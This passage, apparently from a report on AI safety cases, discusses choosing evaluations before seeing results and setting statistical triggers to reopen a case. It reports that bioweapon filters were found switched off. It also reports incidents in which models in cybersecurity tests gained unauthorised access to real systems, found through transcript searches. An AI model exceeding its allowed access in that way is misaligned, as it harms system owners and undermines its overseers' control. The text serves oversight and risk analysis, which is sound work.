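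A developer has a reason to keep testing a model until it passes and then stop. The board should therefore choose the tests before it sees the first result, and include some that could turn an approval into a refusal.

### When deployment data should reopen the case

The probability that a safeguard fails has to include the chance that it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic raised its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post. If a filter misses 1% of the attacks it screens and 5% of attacks never pass through it, the overall miss rate is about 6%.

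The other episode concerns cybersecurity tests that were accidentally connected to the open internet. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts that found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but because the search was checked against only four known incidents, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 47%.

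A developer can decide in advance which observations will reopen the case. Some need no statistics, such as a safeguard that was switched off, a kind of attack missing from the hazard list, or a change to the model or its tools. For near misses, the developer can set a trigger based on the rate assumed in the case. Suppose the assumed rate is two serious filter failures a month, and the trigger is six or more in a month. If the assumed rate is right and the failures are independent, the trigger will go off in only 1.7% of months, or about once in five years. If the true rate has risen to six a month, the trigger has a 55% chance of going off in the first month and an 80% chance within two.

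A developer also has to respond to a trigger faster than the ordinary reporting cycle allows. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its review of the automated-research section on 5 November, 16 weeks after that cutoff. A developer that must wait that long for a new assessment should restrict access in the meantime.
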